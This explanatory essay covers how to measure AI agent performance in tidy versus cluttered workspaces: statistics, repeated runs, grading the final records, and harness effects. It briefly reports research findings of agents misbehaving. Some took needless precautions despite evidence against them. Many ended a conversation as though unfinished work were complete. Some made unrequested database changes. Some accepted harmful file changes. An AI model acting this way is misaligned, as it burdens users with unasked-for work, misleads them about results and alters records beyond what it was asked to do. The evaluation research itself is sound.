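Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks five times in each copy. It passes 156 of 200 runs in the clean copy (78%) and 128 of 200 in the messy one (64%), a loss of 14 percentage points. By task, the changes are:

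| Passes in the messy copy, compared with the clean one | Tasks | Total change in passes |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 22 | 0 |
| One fewer | 8 | −8 |
| Two fewer | 4 | −8 |
| Five fewer | 3 | −15 |
| One more | 3 | +3 |

The standard error of the average difference is about 4.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 23 points. Clutter almost certainly lowered the score, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

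A bootstrap gives a similar interval. A program draws 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats and keeping all ten runs of each task together, then recalculates the difference. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses this method for an experiment of the same size, with 40 tax cases and five runs of each per condition.

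Using the same tasks in both copies makes the estimate much more precise. If the researcher had used 40 different tasks in each copy, and success rates had standard deviations across tasks of 35 and 40 points, the interval would run from about −2 to 30.

Repeated runs also make smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of comparing two models that each get about half of 164 programming questions right. If the researcher compares only the overall scores from one run each, the difference has to be at least 11 points to stand out from chance. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

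Nearly half of the lost passes in the example come from three tasks that the agent always passed in the clean copy and never in the messy one. The agent may have chosen the wrong file every time, or the clutter may have made the tasks impossible. If reviewers find those tasks impossible and drop them, the loss falls to 7 points, with an interval from about 2 to 12. The reviewers should check all 40 tasks without knowing which the agent failed, because otherwise they might excuse only the failures.

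Tasks that share a workspace aren't fully independent, because one confusing folder can affect many of them. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction, which multiplies the number of tasks a test needs by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average number of tasks in a group and r is the correlation between the paired differences for tasks in the same group. With 100 tasks in five workspaces and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the 100 tasks give about as much information as 51 independent ones.

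Running the clean copy against an identical copy is also worthwhile, because the true difference is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of check on two samples from the same model, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If two identical copies often differ by more than their intervals allow, the interval around the 14-point loss is probably too narrow.

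### What to record besides the final answer

A grader can find out why an agent failed, which the pass rate doesn't show, by using the harness's log from the same run to compare the files the agent opened with the files the task needs. For example, if an agent reports the wrong total on a task that needs sales_q3_v2, the log shows whether it had trouble finding that file or opened it but had trouble choosing which file to use.

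Opening a file is weak evidence that the agent used it. If the test builder puts a different northern total in each version of the spreadsheet, the total in the finished summary shows which version the agent relied on. The file versions that Tang and colleagues planted in their workspaces could support a separate score based on this check.

The grader should also compare the whole workspace before and after each run, to catch changes that nobody requested. *Agent-Diff* (2026) grades agents this way on isolated copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Even harmless unrequested changes give the user more to review. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, agents took unnecessary precautions in 11 to 59% of runs, depending on the model and harness, even though they had access to evidence that the precautions weren't needed.

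### ThinkingBox: grading the records over 20 runs

Microsoft's ThinkingBox checks the final records and uses many repeated runs. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might pass this run.

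ThinkingBox instead compares the final database with the correct one. The quiet-room task passes only if the preference is in the booking and the support ticket is marked solved with the right resolution. The agent can look things up in any order and recover from errors. For this task, a language model also judges whether the agent told the guest that the room depends on availability. Every attempt starts from the same records in a fresh session.

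Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 such tasks 20 times each. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Four of the models did as follows:

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
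| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

Astra and Kimi-K3 passed almost the same share of runs, but Astra passed 231 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. Kimi-K3 passed nearly every task at least once, while Astra never passed 147 of them. Even so, a company could rely on Astra much more than on Kimi-K3 for the tasks Astra can do.

A paired test should report this kind of consistency, because clutter could reduce it more than it reduces the average. In the worked example, 15 tasks lost at least one pass. If the agent had passed each of those tasks in all five runs in the clean copy, the share of tasks it always passes would fall by at least 30 points, about twice the drop in the average.

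Li and colleagues also examined nearly 80,000 failed runs from 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent called at least one tool meant to change records, whether or not the call succeeded, and ended the conversation as though the work were complete. In 43%, the final database contained a change that the task did not call for.

The databases are too small for any of this to measure the effect of mess. The retail one has 86 rows, and the largest has 231. Agents can evidently be unreliable even with little to search through, so a researcher needs to repeat runs in both the clean and the messy copy. Some of the variation may also come from the simulated users, whose wording changes from run to run.

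In 477 of the 507 tasks, grading covers only the records, so an agent could make the right changes, describe them wrongly to the user and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this to keep the grading consistent. They also leave out tasks with several defensible outcomes, though such tasks are common in real offices.

### Noise, privacy and cost

A researcher who adds clutter to a tidy workspace can control it, but the result may be unnatural. An added file with a conflicting value, like some in *DuMateBench*, can also make it unclear which answer is right. *No More, No Less* found that distractors mislead agents more when they fit the task, so a researcher could get almost any result by adjusting how closely the distractors match it. Old file versions that people really left behind avoid this problem, and many companies could recover some from backups.

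Real files raise privacy problems, however. For *DuMateBench*, reviewers had to look for personal details, passwords, access keys and confidential files in every reconstructed session. Li and colleagues began with confidential support cases and rebuilt them with invented people and companies. They kept the links between records, such as those between an order and its payment and shipment, but don't claim that their tasks represent the normal mix of office work. A company that tests agents on its own files can avoid much of this work by keeping the test private and publishing only the difference in scores.

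Large workspaces also cost more to run. In *DuMateBench*, Claude Code used about 351,000 tokens per task with Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 million with GLM-5.2. At those rates, the 400 runs in the worked example would use 140 million tokens with Opus and 1.8 billion with GLM. It is cheaper to run a small pilot first and use how much its results vary to decide how many tasks and repeats the full test needs.

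### Which test suits which question

A clean test is better for diagnosing errors. If an agent gets the northern total wrong with only one spreadsheet in the folder, the problem is in its arithmetic or its reading of the file, so evaluators can rule out its file search.

A clean test also suits safety assessments that estimate what a model could do at best, for example to find out whether it could help somebody carry out a cyberattack. An attacker can tidy the files, supply the right documents and try again after a failure, so a low score in a messy workspace could be falsely reassuring. But if the danger is an accident, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a contract, the test needs a messy workspace with valuable files that the agent could mistake for rubbish.

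To forecast everyday performance, evaluators also need to test the agent in a messy workspace, preferably the one where it will work. Each type of task should appear about as often as it does in real use, and some tasks should have no answer in the files. A benchmark based on another organization's files is less reliable for this purpose, because one company may have four versions of every spreadsheet while another has good version control.

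A manager deciding whether to tidy the company's files needs the agent's scores in both the clean and messy workspaces. In the worked example, the agent fails 22% of runs even in the clean copy, so tidying could recover the 14 points lost to mess but would not prevent those other failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the control condition after the first test of an instruction file, because a new model or harness can change the result. A clean copy of a workspace should be kept for the same reason.

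### Versioned workspaces

Tracking file versions for the agent is one way to reduce the loss. Harnesses often convert PDFs and spreadsheets into plain text so agents can search them. If the agent then edits a spreadsheet, the searchable text still contains the old figures, and the agent may use them in its report.

*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects when searchable text is out of date. It stores each piece of text with a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the original file. When the file changes, its hash no longer matches the stored one, and the system labels the text as stale until it has converted the file again. The agent can also open the original files and see a list of everything it has changed since the start.

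The team tested the system on OfficeQA Pro, the benchmark of questions about the Treasury Bulletin, and on APEX-Agents. For each model, they kept the harness the same and varied whether the agent could use the original files, the searchable text or both:

| Benchmark and model | Both | Originals only | Searchable text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro, GPT-5.4 | 64.7 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9 | 55.6 | 54.9 |
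| OfficeQA Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 57.8 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8 | 43.8 | 43.1 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.4 Mini | 44.3 | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.1 | 41.1 | 32.9 |

Agents did best in every case when they had both the searchable text and the original files. Removing the searchable text lowered scores by 8 to 12 points on OfficeQA Pro, where the agent mainly has to find a passage. Removing the originals lowered scores by 5 to 9 points on APEX-Agents, where the agent has to produce or edit files.

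These results support giving agents two ways to read a file, but they provide little evidence about version tracking, which was on in all three conditions. A second experiment comes closer to testing it. On 57 file-editing tasks, showing agents their own changes before they submitted the work raised scores by 2.5 to 8.5 points. With so few tasks, the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. Several members of the team work at Raycaster AI, a company named on the paper, so an independent test would be useful.

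*StagedWorkspace* also tracks only what changes after the agent starts work. It would not reveal which of the manager's four sales spreadsheets was current, since all four were there from the beginning. Somebody would still have to record which was made from which, or leave the agent to work it out.

Tracking changes can also limit damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that summarizes all file changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. In 11 test tasks, a routine command did hidden damage, and without YoloFS no agent reliably prevented it. With YoloFS, Claude noticed that a formatting command had deleted two documentation files, and it restored the earlier version. In other cases, the agent accepted harmful changes because they looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject them before they became permanent.

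A change can also affect files the agent never opened. *StateHarness* (2026) searches a software project for code, tests and documents that an edit may affect, and prompts the agent to review them before it finishes. It currently covers only some kinds of code and plain-text documents, so it would not connect the finance email to a spreadsheet.

### Metadata-assisted search

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* describes a way for agents to find files in fewer steps. Before the agent starts, a program builds two database tables. One lists every file with its path and details such as its type and creation date. The other lists the sections inside each file, with their headings and line numbers. The agent can then find a file and the right lines in it with one database query, whereas it might otherwise have to open many folders. The program follows fixed rules and needs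 no language model, so it can easily rebuild the tables when files change.

With GPT-6 Luna in a basic harness, the tables cut the average cost of a question about the Treasury documents by 32%. Agents reached the files they needed in 5.6 turns, down from 8.1. On programming tasks, agents hardly used the tables, apparently because they already knew how those well-known projects were organized.

There is evidence that the tables lower cost, but none that they improve answers. When Park and colleagues combined the tables with their other techniques, Luna became slightly less accurate, partly because it misinterpreted the tables on some questions. Better search also doesn't identify the correct version. A query for third-quarter sales would return all four spreadsheets, and their creation dates would not show the later correction to sales_q3_v2. A column recording which file replaced which would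 help more, but a program would have trouble filling it in from the files alone.

### Whether the loss belongs to the model

If a better harness removes most of the loss, as one did in *DuMateBench*, blaming the model may seem unfair. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that companies' models tended to do best in those companies' own harnesses, so using one harness for every model can also favor some of them.

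Published scores on OfficeQA Pro can depend heavily on the harness. In the benchmark's own harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 29.3% of the questions correctly when it had to search the whole archive and 46.6% when it was given the right documents. Hua and colleagues describe the second setting as a ceiling, yet the same model scored 63.9% in their harness while searching the whole archive. A clean score is therefore a ceiling only for the harness that produced it. Combining the two views accounts for less than half of the gain from 29.3% to 63.9%, since the model scored about 55% in their harness with either view alone.

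The newest models may depend less on the harness, at least for programming. Park and colleagues ran 100 programming tasks and found that recent models did about as well with only a command line as in Claude Code or Codex. But those tasks come from standard benchmarks, so the differences could be larger in a cluttered workspace.

Whether to count the loss against the model depends on the decision being made. A company buying an agent gets the model and the harness together, so it should count the whole loss. Someone comparing models should run each one in several harnesses. If a model loses 15 points in all of them, the model is probably the cause, but if the loss disappears in one, the model can cope with the clutter. A safety assessor should use the best harness available, because an attacker could do the same.

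What the harness supplies also matters. A search index, a list of recent changes or a one-sentence rule about outdated instruction files helps with many tasks, and a company can set it up once. If the harness names the correct spreadsheet for each request, then the harness or a person has already done part of the job, and the score measures what the model can do with the right files, much as a clean test does.
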